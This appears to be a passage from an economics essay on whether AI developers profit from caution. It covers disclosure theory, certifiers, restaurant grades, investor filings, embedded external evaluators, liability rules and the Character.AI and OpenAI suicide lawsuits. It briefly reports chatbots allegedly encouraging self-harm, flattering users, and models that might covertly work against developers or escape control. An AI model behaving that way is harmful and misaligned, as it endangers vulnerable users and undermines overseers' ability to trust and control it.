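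The clearest consequences came from governments. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. On 14 January xAI said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people on X to show them in revealing clothes, including for subscribers. The timing suggests that official pressure mattered more than any loss of customers, though xAI hasn't published its reasons in enough detail to confirm this. The people in the pictures could also sue, a legal risk separate from any damage to xAI's reputation.

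The available figures show no collapse in demand or funding. On 6 January, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, though investors had probably agreed most of the terms before the scandal began. Later that month the Pentagon said it would use Grok on its networks. Reuters reported estimates from the research firm Apptopia that Grok's share of American chatbot use rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, even though the image tool's harm to other people was discovered almost at once. The tool may have attracted some of the new users, but so may the publicity, Grok's prominent place on X or improvements to the model. Outsiders can't tell whether the tool's permissiveness made money, because xAI published no separate revenue for it.

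## Whether disclosure and certification make caution pay

A reputation for caution forms slowly, and only if customers find out what a developer did. A careful developer can try to speed this up by publishing its test results or asking an outsider to check and vouch for its work. If buyers believe the evidence, they may pay more for the careful model at once, which adds to R in the profit accounts. In theory, the evidence should come out even if no law requires it.

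### Why silence should be bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that buyers will assume the worst about any seller that stays silent. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) explains that this argument assumes disclosure costs nothing and a third party verifies it, so a seller can stay silent but can't lie.

Suppose an outside tester gives every AI model a safety score, and scores range evenly from 0 to 100. Business customers pay $1 a month for each point they expect a model to have. Each developer knows its own score and decides whether to publish it. If nobody publishes, customers pay everyone $50, the average. A developer with a score of 80 can then earn $30 more by publishing, and every other developer above 50 also gains. Once they have all published, customers realise that the silent developers score between 0 and 50, and pay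 them only $25. Developers between 25 and 50 now publish as well, which cuts the price of a silent developer's model to $12.50. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

In Akerlof's used-car market, the best sellers leave because buyers pay them only for average quality, whereas here the best sellers get a higher price by proving their quality. This matters for caution because a developer that raises its score by a point now earns the extra dollar itself, instead of slightly raising the price that everybody gets.

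### Costs, confused buyers and lenient certifiers

Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that when disclosure is costly, sellers of lower-quality goods stay silent. If publishing costs $10 a month in the example, developers that score below 20 don't publish. Their average score is 10, so customers pay them $10. A developer that scores exactly 20 would earn the same amount by publishing, since customers would pay it $20 and publishing would cost $10. A developer that improves from 5 to 18 still stays silent and earns nothing extra. If publishing costs $50, no developer publishes and none has a financial reason to improve.

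Disclosure has drawbacks for an AI developer beyond the fee for a test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns can be real, but they also make convenient excuses, and a customer can't easily tell a real concern from an excuse.

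In 2003 Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty examined buyers who can't understand what a seller discloses. Suppose that in our example each customer negotiates its own price, a share λ of customers understand the score, and the rest pay $50 whatever a developer publishes. With a publishing cost of $10, the score below which developers stay silent rises from 20 to 20/λ. This cut-off is 40 if half of customers understand the score and 80 if a quarter do. If only a fifth do, nobody publishes. Zhang and colleagues' model has a similar threshold, since a reliable AI product is profitable only if enough users understand the evidence. The outcome is worse if customers who don't understand the score find any safety report reassuring, because developers with poor scores will then publish long reports too.

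Unravelling also depends on an honest verifier, and a certifier that developers choose and pay has a reason to be lenient. In the earlier lemons example, a cautious model cost $6 a month more to supply, and informed users valued it at $20 instead of $10. Suppose half the models on sale are cautious, and the certifier passes all of them but also passes a share x of the careless ones. Users who know this will pay 10 + 10/(1 + x) dollars for a certified model and $10 for an uncertified one. On average, a cautious developer can then charge

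10(1 − x)/(1 + x)

dollars more than a careless one.

| Careless models that pass | Extra price for caution | Extra price minus the $6 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10.00 | $4.00 |
| 10% | $8.18 | $2.18 |
| 25% | $6.00 | $0 |
| 50% | $3.33 | −$2.67 |

A certifier can therefore catch half of all carelessly developed models and still leave caution unprofitable. Competition between certifiers may make this worse. It seems to have done so in New York, where garages that tested car emissions tended to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

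Someone else could pay the certifier, but paying it only for catching unsafe companies can make it lax. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that a government pays to inspect AI companies. A thorough regulator spends 1 more than a lax one, and companies see how thorough it is before deciding whether to take risks. Suppose the government pays a bounty of 3 for every unsafe company a regulator catches. If a thorough regulator is good enough at detection, companies behave safely, so it earns no bounty to cover the extra 1 it spent. A lax regulator also catches nobody, but it avoids that expense. Regulators therefore become lax, and companies become unsafe.

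Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found. A thorough regulator then earns 3 − 1 = 2 and a lax one earns nothing. An insurer has a similar incentive, because it pays for the dangers it misses. The scheme works only if the government can discover what regulators miss, so the government still needs its own inspectors. Discovering these misses is difficult with AI, because a dangerous tendency may stay hidden for years.

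### What happened when restaurants posted grades

Restaurant hygiene is the standard test of these ideas, because diners can rarely see the kitchen. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and from January 1998 the county gave every restaurant it inspected a grade card. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined inspection records with confidential tax data on 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, its revenue was on average 5% higher with an A than with a B. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

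The study is famous for the fall in hospital admissions it attributed to the cards, but later work casts doubt on that result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2017), in *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, used data covering many more years and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the cards arrived. Illness then fell sharply across southern California in 1998, and applying the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading gave the same apparent benefit. Ho and colleagues call the original finding erroneous. Their results do not rule out a health benefit from the cards, because a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions, so more careful methods could miss even a large effect.

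The increase in inspection scores is also ambiguous, since inspectors can become more generous. In *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, Daniel Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

The 5% difference in revenue, which reflects what customers spent, matters more than the hospital data in judging whether caution pays. If a restaurant keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar after paying for ingredients, an A adds profit equal to about 3% of its revenue. The restaurant gains if cleaning up costs less than that, whether or not anyone's health improves.

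Los Angeles also offers some evidence on unravelling. In cities that had not yet made display compulsory, restaurants improved almost as much as elsewhere. Jin and Leslie warn that these restaurants may have been preparing for display to become compulsory there too.

Maricopa County in Arizona is a harsher test because it left the choice to restaurants permanently. From October 2011, inspectors asked each manager before starting whether to post a letter grade online. Bederson and colleagues found that restaurants accepted in only 58% of inspections, and that 49% of the inspections where they declined would have earned an A. The managers didn't yet know their grade, which may explain some of the refusals. But the best A restaurants, with the cleanest records and the best customer reviews, were less likely to accept than weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think these restaurants were showing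 that they didn't need a posted grade. A well-known AI developer might reason the same way about certification, and customers would then be wrong to take its lack of a certificate as a bad sign.

The way information is presented also affects how buyers respond. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others, and by a further 9% when Yelp added a warning message. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to receive a second one.

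AI models are harder to grade than restaurant kitchens. In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2005), Leslie warned against applying the lesson of restaurant grades to health insurers, because some customers want low costs and others want the best care. Insurers might also try to raise their grades even if the criteria were poor. AI developers face the same temptation, as Meta's leaderboard entry showed.

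### What people say about labels for AI

No AI product carries a grade card that most customers would recognise, so researchers have tested invented ones. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine using a fictional AI system, such as one that decides which job applicants to interview. Some participants saw a label saying that experts had certified the system as trustworthy. All participants then rated their trust in the system and their intention to use it from 1 to 7.

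The label raised intended use by 1.1 points in an experiment with 128 people, and by more than 2 points in another with 232. Most of these participants were young, lived in Germany and had volunteered through social media or direct messages. In the second experiment, a label that listed the requirements for trustworthy AI increased trust more than a plain label. A third experiment with 846 people, chosen to resemble the British population, found a smaller effect, with an average of 4.04 for a labelled system and 3.40 for the same system without a label.

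The third experiment also tested whether labelling one system lowers people's ratings of another. Participants who had seen no labels rated a second, unlabelled system 3.32 on average, while those who had first rated a labelled system gave it 3.03. Unravelling depends on this reaction, in which people think less of a system without a certificate after seeing one that has it. However, the researchers made the comparison unusually clear by telling participants outright that the second system had no label, which sellers of real products rarely do.

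The label raised the scores people gave about as much for job applications as for music recommendations, so they apparently did not ask for stronger proof when more was at stake. They also could not check whether the certified system was any safer, so a lenient certifier's label would have raised their scores just as much.

A conjoint study is more demanding than asking people to rate their intention to use a product, because participants must choose between products that differ in several features, including price. Researchers use these choices to work out how much of one feature people will give up for another. In 2022, Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert published a conjoint study of AI assistants with more than 1,000 participants in Germany. People valued an assistant that could explain its decisions, but small extra costs offset that value. They hardly cared about energy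 efficiency.

One study tests explanations, which are a feature of the product, and the other tests certificates, which are claims about it. Nobody in either study spent any money, so neither can show that labels increase revenue. A participant can rate their intention half a point higher and still refuse to pay an extra dollar. The restaurant data record actual purchases, but not of AI products. A developer deciding whether to pay for certification therefore has evidence that customers would like it, but very little evidence of what they would pay.

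### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose some AI risks, whether or not their customers ask. Each year they must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they may be liable if they mislead. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as such a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to figures in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026).

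Allmendinger and colleagues compared these warnings with actual incidents. They gathered 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, then used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings before and after. In 950 of these (50%), neither the filings in force before the incident nor the next one mentioned the incident's type of risk.

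For example, in November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings covered the first type of risk but not the second.

Overall, filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. The gap has widened as disclosure has grown.

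| Type of harm | Not disclosed, earlier incidents | Not disclosed, recent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that demean a group | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

The legal standard explains much of this. A filing has to cover what might cost investors money, so harm to other people belongs in it only if the company might bear the cost through a lawsuit, a fine or lost sales. People can complain or sue when a company violates their privacy, but hardly anyone has a personal claim when an AI system damages public debate. In terms of the profit accounts, companies report threats to F and D but can omit an externality that never affects either. The study did not observe costs, so it can't rule out that companies omitted some social harms that were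 financially important.

The size of an incident relative to the company's revenue also matters. A misleading AI image in Google's search results may matter a great deal to the person in it, but it is trivial compared with Alphabet's revenue.

Even the covered half is less informative than it seems. Nearly half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and only about 1% of incidents led a company to revise its warning to refer specifically to what had happened. Companies also have little reason to keep warnings selective, because a broad one offers some legal protection and has almost no downside. Careful and careless companies can therefore use the same wording. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that cybersecurity warnings similarly became a weaker guide to later breaches after official guidance in 2011 led companies to include them regardless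 of their exposure.

The study also leaves out privately owned companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. But a filing from OpenAI would not show customers how often ChatGPT fails compared with Gemini, because the rules don't require that information.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two developers let outsiders examine much more than a finished product. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

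METR decides what to publish. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, including customer data and details of model architecture. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes terms that allow METR to say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

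In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The details for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

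| Evaluator | Staff and time | What the developer can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Information in narrow, preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Confidential information, though not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; what employees say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
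| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Trade secrets and other non-public information; all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and covers computing costs. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

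An unpaid evaluator avoids the usual conflict of interest, but it still depends on the developer for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't restrain Anthropic, because Anthropic can withdraw that access and METR has no authority of its own. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR's right to criticise redactions gives it some leverage, because Anthropic would look bad if it ended the arrangement after a critical report. How much leverage depends on whether anyone who can affect Anthropic's profits would notice.

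Outside auditors may soon become common. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its pilot meets its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible.

### What a buyer can compare

The Los Angeles cards graded every restaurant on one scale and were posted at the door, where customers saw them just before choosing. The new evaluators offer nothing similar. Apollo will report on whether models covertly work against their developers, Transluce on the quality of OpenAI's tests, and METR on Anthropic's risks and practices. A business choosing between Claude and ChatGPT can't compare these reports directly, especially when each report leaves out information under different rules.

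METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to a comparison. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But METR assessed the danger from AI agents working inside each company, not the quality of any model on sale. The companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

This focus makes sense for safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise long before release, and that many depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. But the focus makes the reports less useful to customers choosing between products. If an AI system escapes its developer's control during training, most of the victims may be strangers, and the developer's customers have little reason to pay to protect them.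 Repeatable tests are more useful than deep access for comparing products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related view from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Buyers can at least see which developers admit evaluators and on what terms. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so buyers will be able to see the refusals. Maricopa's website similarly marked restaurants as "not participating", but the label did not persuade most of the reluctant restaurants to take part, even though almost half of them would have earned the top grade. If every large developer has an auditor, having one will no longer distinguish a careful company from a careless one. To tell them apart, buyers would need the auditors to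 use a common scale and publish failures.

Investors may respond sooner than customers. IT之家 reports that in October, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it devoted much of its investor presentation to safety measures. It evidently expected investors to care, though they may have wanted reassurance that safety problems wouldn't disrupt the sale rather than a reason to pay more.

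## Liability for harm, and the limits set by a company's assets

Customers and investors reward caution only as far as it protects them. If a chatbot helps someone scam a stranger who isn't a customer, the stranger has no business to withdraw, and the loss is an externality that the developer does not bear. If a court makes the developer compensate the stranger, the loss becomes a private cost, the term D in the profit accounts. A developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to spend money beforehand on avoiding them. The strength of that incentive depends on the legal rule, the chance that victims sue and win, and how much the developer has to lose.

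### Care and scale under two liability rules

Under strict liability, a company pays for every harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, known as due care. Negligence is the usual rule in American law, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

Suppose every million users of a chatbot create some chance of a $100 million harm to strangers, and the developer can reduce this chance by spending on precautions. Suppose also that courts treat spending $3 million per million users on precautions as due care.

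| Spending on precautions | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Developer's cost, no liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10m | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| $3m | 4% | $4m | $3m | $7m | $3m |
| $6m | 2% | $2m | $6m | $8m | $6m |

The middle row has the lowest total cost to society, $7 million for precautions and harm together. Without liability, the developer spends nothing on precautions. Under strict liability, it bears the whole total, so it chooses the middle row. It makes the same choice under a negligence rule, because spending $3 million on precautions frees it from $10 million of expected damages. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits this result to a 1973 paper by Brown.

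Negligence and strict liability differ in how much they discourage the risky activity itself. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains this with the example of drivers. Under negligence, a driver who always takes due care never has to pay for an accident, so he will go for a drive on a whim even though each extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the damages he can expect to pay.

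In the chatbot example, suppose the developer earns $12 million from its first million users and $9 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million from each successive million, before paying for precautions and damages. Under negligence, each million users costs it $3 million, so it serves four million people. Under strict liability, each million costs it $7 million, so it stops at two million. If the developer's earnings reflect the whole benefit of the chatbot, serving the third and fourth million users costs society $4 million more than the benefit it brings. A developer can therefore train its model with due care and still release it too widely. Negligence gives it little reason to delay a release or exclude some groups of users.

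Strict liability also requires less information, since a court needs to know only what harm the company caused. Under negligence, the court must also work out how much care would have been best and how much the company took. Shavell notes that courts leave out of the standard any behaviour they can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. It is much harder for a court to assess the weight on a reward signal or the point at which training stopped than to check whether an AI product displays a crisis hotline message, so a developer worried only about negligence might add the message without changing the weight.

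When the victims are customers, whether firms take care without liability depends on what the customers know. Shavell's example is food poisoning in restaurants. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they avoid the dangerous ones, so restaurants take care even without liability. If diners know only the average risk, they face the lemons problem, and without liability no restaurant gains by being cleaner. Under strict liability, diners' mistakes about the risk don't matter, because they expect full compensation. Shavell makes an exception for harms that money can't compensate, such as death, and the best-known suits against chatbot companies concern deaths.

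### Where markets and regulators may be enough

In 2010 Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that lawsuits add little to the safety of many widely sold products, because companies that injure customers lose sales and regulators already set safety standards. They found only a few studies of individual products, which gave little sign that liability had reduced accidents further. They also estimated that each dollar paid to a victim requires, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. Those expenses raise prices, which can discourage people from buying products that are worth the risk.

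John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same year that the studies were too few to support such a broad conclusion, and that tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) also serves moral and political purposes that are left out of a cost-benefit comparison. Their reply has limited relevance to AI because many AI harms don't meet Polinsky and Shavell's conditions.

Market pressure works best against mistakes that business customers test for before buying, such as the invented citations that worry a law firm. It works poorly against flattery, since users tend to mistake it for good judgement. It doesn't work at all against harm to outsiders, such as a cyberattack on a hospital with no connection to the developer, because the victim isn't a customer the developer could lose. Regulation doesn't make up for this. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*,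 describes the rules that apply before release as "anemic" and says that tort law will largely govern the most advanced AI until that changes.

Children who talk to companion chatbots are customers, but they may not recognise the danger, and parents who would recognise it don't see the conversations. The market can punish the company only after something has gone badly wrong and the press has reported it.

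### What a company can't pay, it doesn't fear

Liability also assumes that the company can pay. Shavell analysed what happens when it can't in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company with assets A that causes a harm h loses whichever is smaller. Under strict liability, a precaution that reduces the chance of harm from p₀ to p₁ therefore pays for itself only if

cost of the precaution < (p₀ − p₁) × the smaller of h and A.

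A precaution might cost $10 million and reduce the chance of a $5 billion harm from 2% to 1%. It would reduce expected harm by $50 million, so it is worthwhile for society. But a company with $500 million in assets can lose only that amount, so the precaution would save it just $5 million in expected losses, and the company would not take it. The company would need at least $1 billion in assets for the precaution to be worthwhile.

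A negligence rule gives companies a stronger incentive to take the precaution here. If the precaution counts as due care, a company that takes it avoids all liability, so it saves the full 2% of its assets rather than just one percentage point.

| Company's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| $500 million | $5 million | $10 million |
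| $1 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| $5 billion or more | $50 million | $100 million |

The company with $500 million is now exactly on the borderline. This advantage depends on courts making a careless company pay for the whole harm. If courts excuse the company in the half of cases where the harm would have happened even with due care, the saving falls to the strict-liability figure. As in the earlier example, negligence does not limit scale.

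"Assets" here should include the value of future profits, since a company's owners lose those too if it goes bankrupt. A developer that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars has plenty to lose from a $5 billion claim, while one that is running out of cash has almost nothing to lose. But even the largest developer's assets are limited. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the damages would be $10 trillion, and a company already facing bankruptcy would have no further financial reason to prevent a second million deaths.

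### Optimistic developers and unwelcome evidence

A company with ample assets may still ignore damages it doesn't expect to pay. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that is more optimistic than the public about how much its AI will harm others. In their analysis, full liability works only when the developer and the public agree about the risk.

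Suppose a model would earn $50 million and the public thinks it has a 2% chance of causing a $5 billion harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so the public would rather the developer not release it. If the developer thinks the chance is 0.4%, it expects to pay $20 million in damages and releases the model. Charging the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects would correct the decision about full release, but could lead the developer to run too large a trial beforehand. The regulator could adjust the charge if it knew the developer's estimate, but the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

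Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two steps. If the risk looks high enough, the regulator first limits the release to a test group. After the results, it either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI model. This achieves the best possible outcome in their economic model, partly because they assume that everyone sees the test results and that the regulator shares the public's beliefs, which they treat as the right ones to use. A 2023 version of the paper considered developers with limited liability, whose losses are capped. It found that compulsory testing combined with liability still came close to the best outcome, provided that testing was cheap. Testing helps because it can stop a dangerous AI model before the damages exceed what its developer could pay.

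In practice, the developer runs many of the tests and can keep the results to itself. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies on developers to find them.

The incentive to avoid looking for flaws is easiest to see under negligence. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that will cause $100 million of harm and would cost $15 million to fix. If the developer never looks for the flaw, victims have a 10% chance of proving that it was careless, so it expects to pay $10 million. If it looks and finds the flaw, its own records will make carelessness easy to prove, so it has to spend $15 million on the fix. Not looking saves the developer $5 million but leaves society $85 million worse off. Courts can reduce the problem by treating a failure to test as careless in itself, but they then need to know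 what tests a careful developer would have run.

Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay the $100 million either way, so it has a strong reason to look. It still has little reason to publish what it finds, because the results could help victims prove that the model caused their injuries. Developers sometimes publish anyway. In October 2025, OpenAI released estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania, when it was already facing a suit over a user's death.

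### Character.AI in court

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, launched the company in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024 both men returned to Google, which also licensed the company's technology. The Wall Street Journal reported that the deal was worth $2.7 billion and let early investors sell their stakes.

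In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, alleging that the company's platform was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then sued, some alleging that the platform had given their children sexual content or encouraged them to harm themselves or others. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records three more suits in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York.

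The company asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She declined at that stage to treat the output as protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas in the conversations. The ruling didn't decide whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death. But it made damages more likely for developers in a similar position, because choices about how a chatbot behaves could count as product design. According to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025), the company sought an immediate appeal, arguing that its users have a constitutional right to receive information from AI.

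In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that the ban would take full effect by 25 November, after a transition that began with a limit of two hours a day. Teenagers could still make videos and stories, and the company introduced a system for checking ages. The ban comes close to the definition of conservative optimisation, because the company gave up a whole age group's use of open-ended chat for safety. The company said the ban was at least partly a response to questions from regulators. It was also defending several lawsuits at the time, and outsiders can't tell how much each pressure contributed.

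In January 2026 the company agreed to settle five of the families' cases, including Garcia's, so no jury decided whether its chatbots had caused the deaths. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued the company on 8 January, becoming the first state to bring a case over harm by a chatbot. In the complaint, the state's Attorney General alleges that the company designed its characters to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing".

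### Character.AI in bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists its high costs first, then potential liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators. The figures below come from a declaration by Colin Adams, the chief executive, which 404 Media reported and Bot Mutiny summarised. The 2026 figures for computing and staff are monthly averages calculated from eight-month totals.

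| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Pay and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Highest revenue ever, from all sources | $5.3 million |
| Loss, August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Character.ai said that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). In 2026, computing and staff alone cost the company about $9.5 million a month. Even if it had paid no legal bills and matched its best month's revenue every month, it would have lost more than $4 million a month. It had already tried to save money by renting cheaper chips and building on freely available models, and to earn more from advertising and in-app purchases.

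Litigation may have hurt the company beyond its legal bills. Lawsuits can deter investors, and the ban on minors must have cost some revenue, though the company has published no figure for either. Adams also wrote that many employees left because they doubted the company would survive. But the bankruptcy is poor evidence that courts put an unsafe developer out of business.

Character.ai illustrates the judgment-proof problem much better. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) says the company listed assets of $50 million to $100 million. At the rate it was losing money in August, it would have used up that much in 6 to 12 months even without paying damages. A company in that position has little to fear from a verdict two years away. Character.ai also had far less to lose than before its investors sold out in 2024.

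On 2 December the company named the winners of an auction of its assets. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million for the platform, and that Disney will pay $20 million to license some of its technology and acquire certain legal claims. The platform will keep running, but the buyer won't receive the accounts of users under 18. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

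Together the bids come to a little over $52 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Lenders with collateral and the lawyers running the bankruptcy are normally paid before people with injury claims, so any family that has not settled may recover little from the company. Buyers in this kind of sale also usually take the assets free of most earlier claims. Google was also a defendant and joined the January settlement, so at least the families in that settlement did not depend on Character.AI alone.

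A group of state attorneys general tried to use the sale to protect users by demanding that any deal address child safety, age checks and privacy. Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, reports that those objecting to the bidding rules included 40 states and the District of Columbia. The judge indicated that he would overrule the objections, but creditors and states could still object to the sale itself.

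### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

OpenAI has much more to lose than Character.AI. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and discussed methods with him, and that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o, the model he used, to foster dependence. In October they amended the complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

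OpenAI denied in November that it had caused the death. It argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. This defence raises a problem that Shavell analysed in 1980. When both sides can affect the risk, no liability rule based only on their care gives both the right incentives, because each would limit its activity properly only if it bore the whole loss. But there is little reason to expect the threat of losing a lawsuit to make a vulnerable teenager more careful, which favours making the company bear the loss.

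On 6 November 2025, seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California. Four of the cases concerned suicides, including that of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, and three concerned psychological harm to users who survived. No trial had decided any of these claims by the end of 2025. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article lists the Raine and Shamblin complaints among the first large group of tort suits over general-purpose AI models.

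Within a week of the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI had announced parental controls, which it launched at the end of September, and a plan to send sensitive conversations to its more careful reasoning models. It then announced a system to estimate users' ages, and in October it reported that work with more than 170 clinicians had improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

OpenAI was under other pressure besides the lawsuit, so the order of events doesn't show that the suit caused the changes. The company had released GPT-5, which validated users less, almost three weeks before the Raines sued. American regulators began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, California passed a law on them in October, and newspapers were reporting on users who had become delusional. OpenAI may also have started planning some of the changes before the suit. Outsiders would need internal documents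 showing what OpenAI planned before August, and why it changed its plans, to separate the lawsuit's effect from the others.

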